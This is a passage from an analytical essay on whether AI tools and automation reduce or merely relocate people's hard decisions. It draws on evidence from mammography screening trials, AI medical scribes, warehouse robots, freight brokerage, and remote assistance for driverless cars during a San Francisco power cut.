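A list works when someone can foresee the choices, which nobody can do for a general-purpose agent. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) that it retired much of the detailed guidance on style because more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI still sets firm boundaries, and its models remain subject to human oversight.

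This shifts decisions from the people who write policy to the model, which makes them when a case comes up. OpenAI's staff have to foresee fewer conflicts between values such as honesty and care. But overseers may find their job harder, because judging whether a model struck a reasonable balance between two values can itself be a hard decision, while checking whether it broke a rule is often routine.

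### One policy decision or thousands of case decisions

A radiology department that sets a threshold once may never again have to decide what to do with some of its normal images. Whether this policy reduces the burden of hard decisions or moves it to an earlier stage depends on how much it leaves for people to do.

Let the burden of deciding one case be 1. If a policy takes P to write, covers n cases, and still leaves a share e of them to people, each with a burden of w, then:

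Burden with the policy = P + n × e × w

Suppose writing the policy is as heavy as 500 case decisions, 5% of cases still reach a person, and each of these is three times as heavy as before because the person has to justify departing from the policy. Over 10,000 cases, the total burden is 500 + 1,500 = 2,000, which is 80% less than deciding them one by one. Over 200 cases, it is 500 + 30 = 530, which is more than twice as much. The policy reduces the total burden only above about 590 cases.

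By this measure, a good policy for a common decision reduces the burden, even though choosing the policy is harder than any of the decisions it replaces. The people who write it can take weeks, consult patients and look at the evidence, while someone deciding case by case may have five minutes at the end of a shift. An agent can help them by showing what each option would have meant for last year's cases. Patients also get the same treatment whoever is on duty. A policy for the last intensive-care bed may never reach 590 cases in one hospital, but the hospital might still want it for fairness.

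A serious counterargument is that nobody can write the whole policy in advance. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* points out that people often find it easier to judge a particular case than to state the rule behind their judgment. A company may not realise that it wants a human to approve large refunds until an agent pays out its first four-figure one. Software trained to imitate people's past judgments doesn't fully solve this, because it can match every one of them and still differ from those people on a new kind of case. Policies also go out of date as products, laws and expectations change. Each revision adds to P, and in the example, a policy that needs rewriting every 500 cases never breaks even.

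A mistake in a policy also affects more people than a mistake in a single case. If 20 radiologists each use their own judgment and one is too lenient, about a twentieth of the patients are at risk. If the department sets its threshold too low, every patient whose image the software reads is at risk, and no colleague's different decisions will reveal the problem. But the department can correct a threshold in an afternoon, much faster than it could change the habits of 20 people.

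The formula also leaves out who bears the remaining burden. The committee that wrote the rule for the last bed won't be in the room when a nurse tells the family of the patient who didn't get it, and the nurse may become the "moral crumple zone", blamed for a decision that somebody else made a year earlier. The total burden can fall by 80% while the nurse takes as much blame as before. To find out whether that has happened, a hospital would have to count the appeals, exceptions and conversations with families as well as the decisions its staff no longer make.

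## Evidence from healthcare

Breast screening programmes already do some of this counting by recording routine readings and disputed cases separately. In the largest trial, AI software removed almost half of the routine readings and left the number of disputed cases about the same. Other ways of using such software cut the reading just as much but sent far more cases to arbitration. In outpatient clinics, where AI tools draft doctors' notes, extra visits seem to have taken up about half the time saved. Like the colonoscopy software, these tools aren't full AI agents, but hospitals have measured them more carefully than most organisations have measured their agents.

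### Double reading and arbitration

In most European screening programmes, two readers, usually radiologists, look at each mammogram (a breast X-ray) and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes this as repetitive work, with hundreds of images to read each week, most of which show no sign of cancer. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) found a median reading time of 25 seconds in Norway.

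If the two readers disagree, the case goes to arbitration, which Swedish programmes call a consensus meeting. Usually two or three people look at the images again and decide. Some centres arbitrate only disagreements, while others arbitrate every mammogram that either reader wants to recall.

Arbitration is a reasonable proxy for a hard decision because the image is ambiguous, a missed cancer can be fatal, and a needless recall causes anxiety and sometimes an invasive test. The proxy is imperfect, since a reader may agonise over an image that never reaches arbitration, and two readers may disagree about something a third person can dismiss in seconds.

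### The MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI-supported reading worked. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one read the rest, so the software never closed a case on its own. It also marked suspicious spots on the riskier images, and radiologists were supposed to look at each image themselves before displaying the marks.

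| | With AI support | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Arbitrations | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The number of readings fell by 44%, while the share of women whose case went to arbitration barely changed, from 3.7% to 3.8%. Radiologists also found 29% more cancers with almost no extra false alarms.

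The last row comes from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next screening or within two years of a woman's last one. Their rate is a good test of whether a programme has shifted its problems to a later time. If single reading had saved effort by missing tumours, doctors would have diagnosed many of them later as interval cancers, often with harder treatment decisions to make. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper end is below the trial's preset limit of 20% higher, so the result rules out a large shift of this kind.

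The Norwegian study's planning figures give a rough idea of the hours involved. They are one minute for a reading, 12.5 minutes of radiologists' time for an arbitration (five minutes each for two or three people) and an hour to assess a recalled woman. On those figures, the 48,444 fewer readings in MASAI saved about 807 hours. The 65 additional arbitrations took about 14 hours and the 83 additional recalls took 83, so the net saving was about 710 hours. This estimate excludes time spent treating the 76 additional cancers, some of which doctors would otherwise have had to treat later.

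That is a large reduction in work, but mostly in easy work. Radiologists held as many consensus meetings as before, over fewer readings, so there were 33 for every 1,000 readings instead of 18. They also had to decide when to overrule the software, which ordinary double reading doesn't involve. The software labelled 655 mammograms as extra high risk, and radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They recalled only 39% of them, so they overruled a strong warning about 400 times. They seem to have done this well, given how little the number of false alarms rose.

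For about 92% of mammograms, only one radiologist did the first reading, so no colleague could catch an oversight. That could make each reading feel like a greater responsibility, even if the images are no harder to read, but MASAI did not measure whether it did. The trial also involved just 16 radiologists, most very experienced, and one brand of software in a region with low recall rates.

### Why arbitration rises in some workflows

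MASAI is one of 19 ways of using AI in screening that Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, compared in a systematic review. The review covers 13 studies and about a million examinations. Some of its results look like MASAI's or better, and others look like a textbook case of relocation:

| Where | What the software does | Type of study | First readings | Arbitrations |
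|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden (MASAI) | Chooses one or two readers | Randomised trial | −44% | About 0% |
| Sweden (ScreenTrustCAD) | Replaces the second reader | Prospective trial | −50% | −21% |
| Sweden (Malmö) | Clears low-risk images; two people read the rest | Simulation | −49% | −28% |
| Turkey | Clears low-risk images and recalls high-risk ones; one person reads the rest | Simulation | −70% | −29% |
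| Denmark, stricter threshold | Replaces the second reader | Simulation | −50% | +38% |
| Denmark, looser threshold | Replaces the second reader | Simulation | −50% | +78% |
| Australia, stricter threshold | Replaces the second reader | Simulation | −50% | +113% |
| Australia, looser threshold | Replaces the second reader | Simulation | −50% | +305% |

The workflow explains much of the difference. When software sorts the mammograms, most of them have only one reader or none, so two readers cannot disagree. When software replaces the second reader, every image still gets two assessments, and the software's assessment may differ from a person's far more often than a colleague's would.

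Let h be the share of mammograms that the human reader flags, s the share that the software flags, and b the share that both flag. Then:

Share in dispute = h + s − 2b

Two radiologists with similar training tend to flag the same images, which makes b large. Some of their agreement may also be deference. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) covers five British screening services, and in four of them the second reader knew the first reader's decision. Software that reads independently isn't influenced by anyone else's decision, and the additional disputes include some cancers that both people would have missed.

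The threshold for flagging an image determines s. In the Danish simulation, choosing the stricter threshold over the looser one avoided about 2,800 arbitrations among 257,671 examinations, but the programme would have found about 100 fewer cancers, or roughly one fewer for every 27 arbitrations avoided. Sorting also led to missed cancers in the Malmö simulation, where clearing half the images without a reader reduced the number found from 127 to 121.

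A threshold that worked on old images may not work on new ones. In 2023, Kelly and colleagues ran Google's software at 12 London screening sites without letting it affect patients' care, using a threshold based on data from 2016. The software flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. Even if the software had flagged every woman the readers did, it would have disagreed with them about at least 7% of women at each service. The researchers raised the threshold after about two weeks, which lowered the software's rates to 6.7% and 10%. In a live service, the disagreements during those two weeks would have sent many cases to arbitration.

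The large increases in the table all come from simulations, while neither of the two prospective trials found an increase when software replaced a reader. The increases may still be real. In a simulation, researchers run the software on old mammograms and count how often it disagrees with the first reader's original decision. This is a sound way to count disputes, provided the first reader would have decided the same way with software as a partner. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023), the largest such study, found that arbitration would have risen from 3.3% to 12.3% of cases, while total human workload would have fallen by 30% to 45%.

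Simulations give much weaker evidence of how the disputes would end. They usually reuse the original arbitrators' decisions, or the second reader's opinion if there was no arbitration, but neither the arbitrators nor the second reader had seen the software's marks. ScreenTrustCAD avoided this problem by holding real consensus meetings. The software and two radiologists read the same 55,581 mammograms, and the software plus one radiologist sent fewer of them to consensus than the two radiologists did. When the software joined both radiologists as a third reader, consensus cases rose by 38%.

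### Less reading, more disputes

Kelly and colleagues also simulated what would happen if their software replaced the second reader at all five services. They counted each arbitration as five ordinary readings. About 7% of the mammograms were unsuitable for the software and still needed two human readers. Scaled to 10,000 women, their totals are:

| | Two readers | One reader and software |
|---|---|---|
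| First readings | 20,000 | 10,719 |
| Arbitrations | 619 | 993 |
| Time for arbitrations, in readings | 3,097 | 4,965 |
| Total time, in readings | 23,097 | 15,684 |

Total reading time falls by 32% although disputed cases rise by 60%. People spend 32% of that time on disputed cases, up from 13%. The saving would disappear only if each arbitration took at least as long as 25 readings.

An arbitration probably doesn't take that long, but five readings may be too low an estimate. The average times recorded in Norway imply that an arbitration takes about as long as eight readings, which would reduce the saving to 25%. With the Norwegian planning figure of 12.5, the saving would be 17%.

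Whether this counts as relief depends on who arbitrates. Kelly and colleagues point out that some British services let radiographers (the staff who take the images, some of whom also train to read them) do first readings but not arbitrations. In such a service, the software would save radiographers' time but send 60% more disputed cases to a smaller group of senior readers. The fourth premise predicts this shift, which would happen even as total effort fell by about a third.

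Not every dispute is a hard decision, however. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) timed real reviews with a stopwatch at a screening service in Aberdeen. Two people read each mammogram as usual. If they cleared a woman but the software flagged her, two or three senior readers reviewed her mammogram.

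| Length of review | Cases | Recalled | Cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 | 7 | 3 |
| 30 to 60 seconds | 357 | 19 | 4 |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 114 | 19 | 2 |
| 2 to 5 minutes | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| Not recorded | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The software flagged 1,345 women in this way, and nine out of ten reviews took a minute or less. In more than half of the dismissed cases, an earlier mammogram showed that the spot hadn't changed. Most of these alarms were annoying but added little burden, and software that could compare a woman's old and new images would presumably raise fewer of them.

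But a quick review can still have high stakes. Seven of the 11 cancers turned up in reviews of a minute or less. About 8 in 1,000 of the flagged women had cancer, close to the rate that ordinary screening found among all the women. The senior readers therefore had to stay alert through a second set of mostly normal images, from women whom two colleagues had already cleared.

Arbitrators can also overrule the software when it is right. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 old cases from two London centres, some read by two humans and some by one human and Google's software. Before arbitration, the human and software together had flagged 32% of the cancers that later appeared between screenings, compared with 15% for two humans. After arbitration, the figures fell to 9% and 6% because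 the arbitrators had overruled most of the correct warnings.

The readers often had good reason to overrule the software. In 36 of 84 overruled cancers whose position was known, it had marked the wrong place. The readers also knew that no woman's treatment depended on their answers, which may have affected their judgements. Even so, a programme that gives arbitrators more cases may gain little unless they can tell good warnings from bad ones.

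Local rules also affected how much arbitration increased at the two centres. The first arbitrated only disagreements, and its arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158 (142%). The second already arbitrated every recall, and its arbitrations rose from 2,558 to 3,125 (22%). Both used the same program, but a hospital that saw only the percentages could conclude that the second centre had better software.

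### How much of a radiologist's work is screening

Saving much of the time spent on one task can reduce the total workload only slightly. Hovda and colleagues estimated how much radiologist time Norway's 16 breast centres would save if software replaced one of the two readers of each screening mammogram. The centres had 70.7 full-time radiologist positions in 2024. Reading screening mammograms took up 6.5 of them, about 9%, even assuming a generous one minute per reading. Halving the reading would save about 3.3 positions, or 4.5% of the radiologists' total work.

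Screening also creates slower work. Consensus meetings took 2.9 positions and assessing recalled women took 6.2. If the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, recall assessments would take 10.8 positions, and the additional 4.6 would more than cancel the saving. By my arithmetic, a recall rate of about 4.9% would be enough to cancel it.

 Extra recalls would hurt most in a clinic that has already "gone solid" .

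Norway sends every mammogram that either reader flags to a consensus meeting, as the second London centre does. If Norway's arbitrations also rose by 22%, the increase would use up about 0.6 of the 3.3 positions saved.

The software may still be worth buying. Hovda and colleagues conclude that its main benefit may be finding more cancers, which fits MASAI. But a hospital that expected halved reading to solve its shortage of radiologists would be disappointed, and it might schedule more work than its radiologists have time for.

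### A working day without normal images

Some radiologists worry about the opposite problem, that software will take too much of the easy work. Parikh and Lexa (2026), in *Radiologist burnout*, argue that a steady flow of normal images lets radiologists recalibrate their sense of normal anatomy. Teachers also need such images to train the next generation. Spending the whole day on very complex scans, such as those of brain tumours after surgery, might be stressful. A further complication in the United States is that many practices pay by volume of work, regardless of how complex each case is.

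The argument fits breast screening badly, though it is plausible. In MASAI a person still read every mammogram. Even if software cleared half of all mammograms without missing a cancer, the cancer rate among the rest would rise only from about 5 to 10 in 1,000, so 99% of those images would still show no cancer. A higher rate may even help. MASAI's designers let radiologists see the risk scores partly to make them more alert with high-risk images and less likely to raise false alarms with low-risk ones.

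The worry makes more sense where normal images are already a minority. In the Danish chest X-ray study, 37% of the images were normal. With the looser of the two thresholds, the software would report about half of the normal images, and only 22% of the images left for radiologists would be normal. As with the insurance clerk, the effect depends on whether the department fills the freed time with more abnormal images.

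Parikh and Lexa found only two studies that measured AI use and burnout among radiologists with an established questionnaire. Both were from China, and their results conflict. In a national survey of 6,726 radiologists, burnout was slightly more common among those who used AI (40.9% against 38.6%), and heavier use was associated with more burnout. The association was stronger among radiologists with a high workload or a low opinion of AI. The other survey, of staff in 68 public hospitals, found less burnout among radiologists who had used AI for longer. Both surveys collected data only once, so neither shows whether AI use affects burnout. Overworked departments may be quicker to buy AI, and radiologists who dislike it may stop using it.

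Andrew Moriarity, who heads a radiology practice in Michigan and calls himself an AI optimist, told Issue Number One, a journalism site at the City University of New York, "I have to make more decisions every single day because of the AI." He blamed false alarms and invented findings that someone has to check. This checking is the term K from the example office, and if the software is poor enough, it can take more work than the software saves in reading. His account is one person's experience with the products his practice uses.

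### Where the time saved by AI scribes went

An AI scribe listens to a conversation between a clinician and a patient and drafts the note for the medical record. It takes over writing but not medical decisions, so it is a good test of how people use the time they get back. In *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (2026), Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems, of whom 1,809 adopted a scribe. They compared changes in the adopters' work with changes in the other clinicians' work over the same period.

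For every eight hours of scheduled patient time, adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation and 13.4 fewer minutes in the electronic record overall. The difference suggests that some of the time saved went to other work in the record, perhaps checking the drafts or answering patients' messages. Record work outside scheduled hours fell by 3.1 minutes, which could be due to chance. Adopters also saw 0.49 more patients a week than expected from the comparison.

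To estimate how much of the saved time those visits took up, suppose a clinician has 20 scheduled hours a week. The scribe then saves 40 minutes of documentation a week. Adopters had averaged 28.2 visits a week, so if visits fill the schedule, each takes about 43 minutes. The extra 0.49 of a visit then takes about 21 minutes, or about 52% of the time saved. If a visit takes only 30 minutes and the rest of the schedule goes to other things, the share is 37%.

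As long as visits fill the schedule, the number of weekly hours does not affect the share, because longer hours raise the time saved and the length of a visit by the same proportion. The number of extra visits is much less certain, and its 95% confidence interval of 0.17 to 0.81 would put the share anywhere from 18% to 86%. Counting the record work that each visit brings outside scheduled hours would raise the share.

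The average hides large differences between groups. The last column makes the same assumption that visits fill the schedule:

| Group | Documentation minutes saved per 8 hours | Visits a week before | Extra visits a week | Share of saving absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adopters | 16.0 | 28.2 | 0.49 | 52% |
| Primary care | 26.9 | 36.3 | 0.18 | 9% |
| Medical specialties | 12.5 | 24.8 | 0.67 | 104% |
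| Attending (senior) physicians | 13.3 | 27.9 | 0.24 | 31% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 27.6 | 30.7 | 1.94 | 110% |

Primary care clinicians seem to have kept nearly all the time they saved, while clinicians in the medical specialties spent all of theirs on extra visits. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants also spent all their saved time on extra visits, perhaps because they have less say over their schedules than senior physicians do, though the study didn't test that explanation. The figures for primary care and senior physicians are also consistent with no extra visits.

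Two details count against reading the "extra" visits as the partial rebound that the law of stretched systems predicts. None of the health systems required adopters to book more patients. Weekly visits also fell in both groups, from 28.2 to 26.8 among adopters and from 26.3 to 24.5 among the others, so the "extra" visits reflect a smaller decline among adopters. The adopters had mostly chosen to use a scribe, so they may have been keeping their clinics busy anyway. However, the best data cover only about five months after adoption, which is too short a time for most managers to have rewritten their targets.

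An AI scribe makes none of a clinician's hard decisions, so 1.7% more visits should mean about 1.7% more of those decisions. The clinician also has the new task of checking the scribe's draft for mistakes. Patients who got an appointment sooner would think the added burden worthwhile.

A study at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) found a larger effect. Among 1,565 physicians, those who adopted a scribe billed 5.8% more work a week than those who didn't, measured in the units that American insurers use to set payment. But they had only 2.8% more visits, so about half of the increase must have come from billing more per visit. Physicians may have done more for each patient, or fuller notes may have justified a higher charge for the same care, which would raise revenue without adding any decisions. Jay Holmgren, the lead author, said the study could not determine how much each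 contributed. UCSF was also one of the five health systems in the larger study, so its result is not independent confirmation.

Scribes may help clinicians' well-being even where they save little time. Rotenstein and colleagues did not measure burnout, but they cite earlier evidence that scribes reduce it, and suggest that clinicians may value swapping documentation for other kinds of patient care. The two randomised trials they describe found modest time savings. The first compared two scribe products with using no scribe, and only one of the products reduced documentation time, by 9.5%. In the second, clinicians with scribes spent less time in the record overall, but their work outside working hours did not change significantly once the researchers excluded outliers.

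Lower burnout would be a benefit, but it wouldn't show that the burden of hard decisions had fallen. A doctor who no longer types notes at home may feel much better about the job while still facing diagnoses that are just as difficult.

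## Evidence from logistics

Researchers have timed the work of radiologists and of doctors who use AI scribes, but logistics companies mostly publish figures such as rides, shipments per employee or the number of robots. These figures show that automation has removed much human work, but they seldom show whether the remaining decisions have become harder. Driverless taxis seem to have relieved people of many hard decisions on ordinary days. However, a power cut in San Francisco and a winter storm that disrupted Southwest Airlines show that automated systems can also leave people with thousands of decisions at once, when they have the least time to make them.

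### Robots and injuries in Amazon's warehouses

In a traditional warehouse, workers walk the aisles to collect goods. In Amazon's robotic warehouses, wheeled robots bring the shelves to workers, who stand at a station and pick the items shown on a screen. Automation of this kind can raise productivity two- to fourfold, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025). It describes a study by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran, who used annual injury records from 141 Amazon fulfilment centres between 2016 and 2020 to test whether robots made the work safer.

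In warehouses where Amazon introduced robots, the rate of severe injuries, which made someone miss work, was 40% lower, but the rate of other injuries was 77% higher. Burtch and colleagues had reason to expect both results, because robots can take over dangerous tasks while leaving people with faster and more repetitive ones. On these estimates, a warehouse's total number of injuries would fall only if more than about two thirds of them had been severe.

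A simpler comparison gives the opposite result for serious injuries. OnLabor cites a report by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, which found 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's robotic sites in 2019, more than 54% above the rate at its other sites. The results differ partly because the coalition also counts injuries that put someone on light duty. Robotic sites may also be larger or handle different goods. Burtch and colleagues had several years of records, which help separate the effect of robots from such differences, but Amazon didn't choose at random which warehouses to automate.

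None of these figures measures decisions. Someone who picks items twice as fast may well strain a wrist, but the software has already chosen the item and the shelf, so the job involves few hard decisions. The physical pace of work can rise while the burden of decisions stays the same or falls.

The robots leave some exceptions to people. Fortune (2019) described an Amazon worker who entered the robots' fenced area to pick up fallen toys and clear traffic jams, wearing a belt that made nearby robots stop. She called the job "a little nerve-racking at first". The work involves some danger, but what to do about a fallen toy is usually obvious. Amazon had more than 200,000 of these robots at the time, twice as many as a year earlier. Injury records can't show whether clearing up after them became harder as their number grew.

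### Shipments per employee at a freight broker

A freight broker finds trucks for companies with goods to ship. The work includes quoting a price, choosing a trucking company, booking the pick-up and checking that the load arrives. C.H. Robinson, a large American broker, is using AI to automate "the quote-to-cash lifecycle of a load", according to a statement by its chief executive, Dave Bozeman, quoted in Inside Logistics.

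In the third quarter of 2025, C.H. Robinson's North American trucking business handled about 3% more volume than a year earlier. Each employee handled 40% more shipments a day than at the end of 2022, according to FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson’s AI strategy boosts 2026 financial forecast*. If volume had stayed level over those years, the work would have needed 29% fewer people.

C.H. Robinson's figures don't show whether each employee now faces more or fewer hard decisions. When a refrigerated truck breaks down on the way to a supermarket, for example, someone has to choose between paying several times the usual price for a replacement and risking the food. If the share of loads that go wrong hasn't changed, an employee who handles 40% more shipments than in 2022 also faces 40% more of these problems, unless AI settles some of them. AI would have to settle about 29% to keep the number from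 rising. It may settle far more, which would make the job easier than it was in 2022. To show which is true, the company would have to publish the number of problem loads that reach each employee and the time the employee has to deal with them.

The freight market makes the productivity figure harder to interpret. In the company's results on Business Wire, Bozeman said the Cass index, which tracks freight shipments, had its lowest third-quarter reading since the financial crisis of 2009. A brokerage might cut staff in such a market with or without AI. Trucks are also easier to find when demand is low, so a smaller staff can cope. When demand recovers, trucking companies will turn down more loads in favor of better-paid ones, and the remaining brokers will have to find replacement trucks at short notice. A productivity gain during a slump is therefore weak evidence that the staff could handle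 a busy year.

Executives gave these figures to investors, who care about output per employee and have less reason to ask how the employees are coping. The company raised its profit target for 2026, so the pressure for more output will probably continue.

### What remote staff decide for driverless cars

Driverless vehicles provide better evidence because their operators have described what the software passes to people. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the remote staff who help their vehicles, and he later published the replies. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares these staff to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. If an Aurora truck meets an unusual road closure, it can request help. A person looks at the situation and suggests what to do, and the software follows the suggestion only if it can do so safely.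 If nobody answers, the truck is designed to pull off the road.

Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, works in a similar way. Its remote staff wait in a pool for the next request from any car, rather than watching particular cars. A request might be to check whether the car is clean or to suggest a path around an obstacle. In its reply to Markey, Waymo said that staff answer requests in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. A senior team in the United States handles collisions and talks to the police. Tesla's staff can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour, as a last resort.

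Most of these requests probably don't involve hard decisions, but a quick answer can still have serious consequences. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave the Waymo incorrect information. All seven companies had assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice.

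The latest staffing figure, from Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), is for February 2026, when about 70 remote staff were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one person for every 43. Herger's *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (2026) puts the fleet at between 4,000 and 4,500 by October. If the number on duty hadn't changed, each person would then have had about 60 vehicles.

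That ratio means little without the number of requests, which all seven companies refused to disclose. But Waymo's cars were driving about 4 million miles a week in February, or 340 miles of driving every hour for each person on duty. The table shows how busy each person would be at various request rates if each request took 30 seconds.

| Miles between requests | Requests per person per hour | Share of time busy |
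|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 3% |
| 20 | 17 | 14% |
| 10 | 34 | 28% |
| 5 | 68 | 57% |
| 3 | 113 | 94% |

Staff would spend most of their time waiting at one request every 100 miles, but at one every three miles they would work almost without pause, even if the cars were barely delayed. A lone reviewer who is busy 95% of the time builds up a long queue, but 70 people sharing one queue would answer after an average wait of about four seconds when each is busy 94% of the time. Short waits for the cars therefore don't show that the staff have an easy job. Shifts also differ between companies. Aurora's staff work 12 hours at a time, while May Mobility's work less than eight and take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

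### Where the burden fell

Even at the highest rate in the table, Waymo's service needs far fewer human decisions than 3,000 taxis with drivers. It also removes some of the hardest ones, such as whether to brake or swerve with half a second to decide. Waymo's remote staff never make that choice, because its software handles everything that needs an immediate reaction.

Waymo's software seems to make driving decisions well. The company reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had over more than 270 million miles (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*). This is Waymo's own comparison, but the difference is large, and it counts against the premise that people must keep the hard decisions.

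Some of the decisions left to remote staff have also disappeared. Motional, another robotaxi company, told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in early 2026. If its cars needed other kinds of help as often as before, total interactions per mile would have fallen by 89%. But Motional gave only the shares, so the total may have fallen less, or not at all, if other requests became more common.

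Meanwhile, the volume of rides has grown, as the law of stretched systems predicts. Waymo went from more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026 to more than half a million by November. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports a record 1.5 million rides in California in September. If Waymo multiplies its fleet by five without adding remote staff, requests per mile must fall by 80% to keep each person's workload level. Waymo told Markey that the rate has been falling and that it will adjust its staffing. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, described a more cautious approach. It monitors how busy its remote staff are and can take cars out of service when they are stretched, which lets it match the volume of work to the staff available.

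A low request rate is good only if the cars still request help when they need it. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several of them had entered a stretch closed for construction. A car that drives into a closed lane without requesting help keeps the request rate low and creates no work for the remote staff, but police or construction workers may have to deal with it.

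### When hundreds of cars need help at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person for confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment. The checks had worked during smaller power cuts.

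In a filing to California's public utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. There was little trouble until about 5 p.m., when requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply, which made the traffic worse. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area during those 11 hours. Several reports described these as more than 1,500 stalled cars, but one car could stop many times, and ordinary traffic caused some of the stops. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of the stops.

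The average workload was small, but requests arriving together could still have caused delays. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every crossing had needed a 30-second answer, the answers would have taken about 58 hours of staff time, and a team of 70 works 770 hours between noon and 11 p.m. But if all these requests had come within a single hour, they would have filled 83% of the team's time, not counting help for cars in other cities. If all 829 cars had requested help at the same moment, the team would have needed six minutes to answer them all, even with no other work.

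Pooling staff works well when cars need help at unrelated times, because a busy moment in one city usually coincides with a quiet one in another. This advantage disappears in a power cut, when hundreds of cars have the same problem at once. The delays then create new problems. Bryant Walker Smith, a law scholar, noted in a piece for Stanford CIS that some robotaxis were blocking others and might have to be freed in a particular order. That is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately. Deciding how to untangle a jam of stationary cars can be hard, unlike confirming that a car may cross a junction.

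Waymo's explanation may be incomplete. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, so some cars may have lost contact with the staff. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, blamed management more than software. He told Fortune (2025) that Waymo had been unable to help so many cars at once and should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began having problems. That was a hard decision too, since stopping early would have left passengers without a ride in a city with failing traffic lights.

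Much of the burden moved to people outside Waymo. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline for emergency services. In KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, the head of the city's emergency department says its dispatchers called the hotline 31 times. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires. A firefighter blocked by a robotaxi has to choose between waiting for the company and leaving the emergency to move the car. Waymo's count of requests wouldn't include any of these decisions.

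Waymo has since removed the cause of most of these requests. It can now tell its cars that a whole region has lost power, so at dark signals "they don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", a product director says in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). Somebody still has to decide when to send the message, and a mistake would affect every car in the area. But that one decision replaces thousands, which reduces the burden rather than only relocating it.

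The fix covers power cuts, but an earthquake might raise questions that nobody has prepared for. From July 2026, a California law also requires companies to let emergency services reach a human operator within 30 seconds. That should spare dispatchers another 53-minute wait, if Waymo has enough people to answer. At a city hearing in March, its representatives would not say how many extra staff it had hired for such surges.

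### Southwest Airlines in December 2022

Southwest had a much larger failure of this kind before today's AI agents existed. The airline cancelled some flights ahead of a winter storm, as it usually did, but the storm was worse than expected and Southwest had to cancel many more at short notice. In Travel Weekly's *Did an unrealistic schedule precede Southwest's meltdown?*, the airline's chief operating officer, Andrew Watterson, explains that these late cancellations overwhelmed SkySolver, the software that assigned crews to flights. The airline fell behind and couldn't catch up.

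When a storm hit during the 2022 holidays, Southwest cancelled 16,900 flights in 11 days and stranded more than two million passengers, according to ch-aviation. Fox Business' *Southwest Airlines reaches $140M settlement with DOT for 2022 holiday debacle* reports that most other airlines recovered much sooner.

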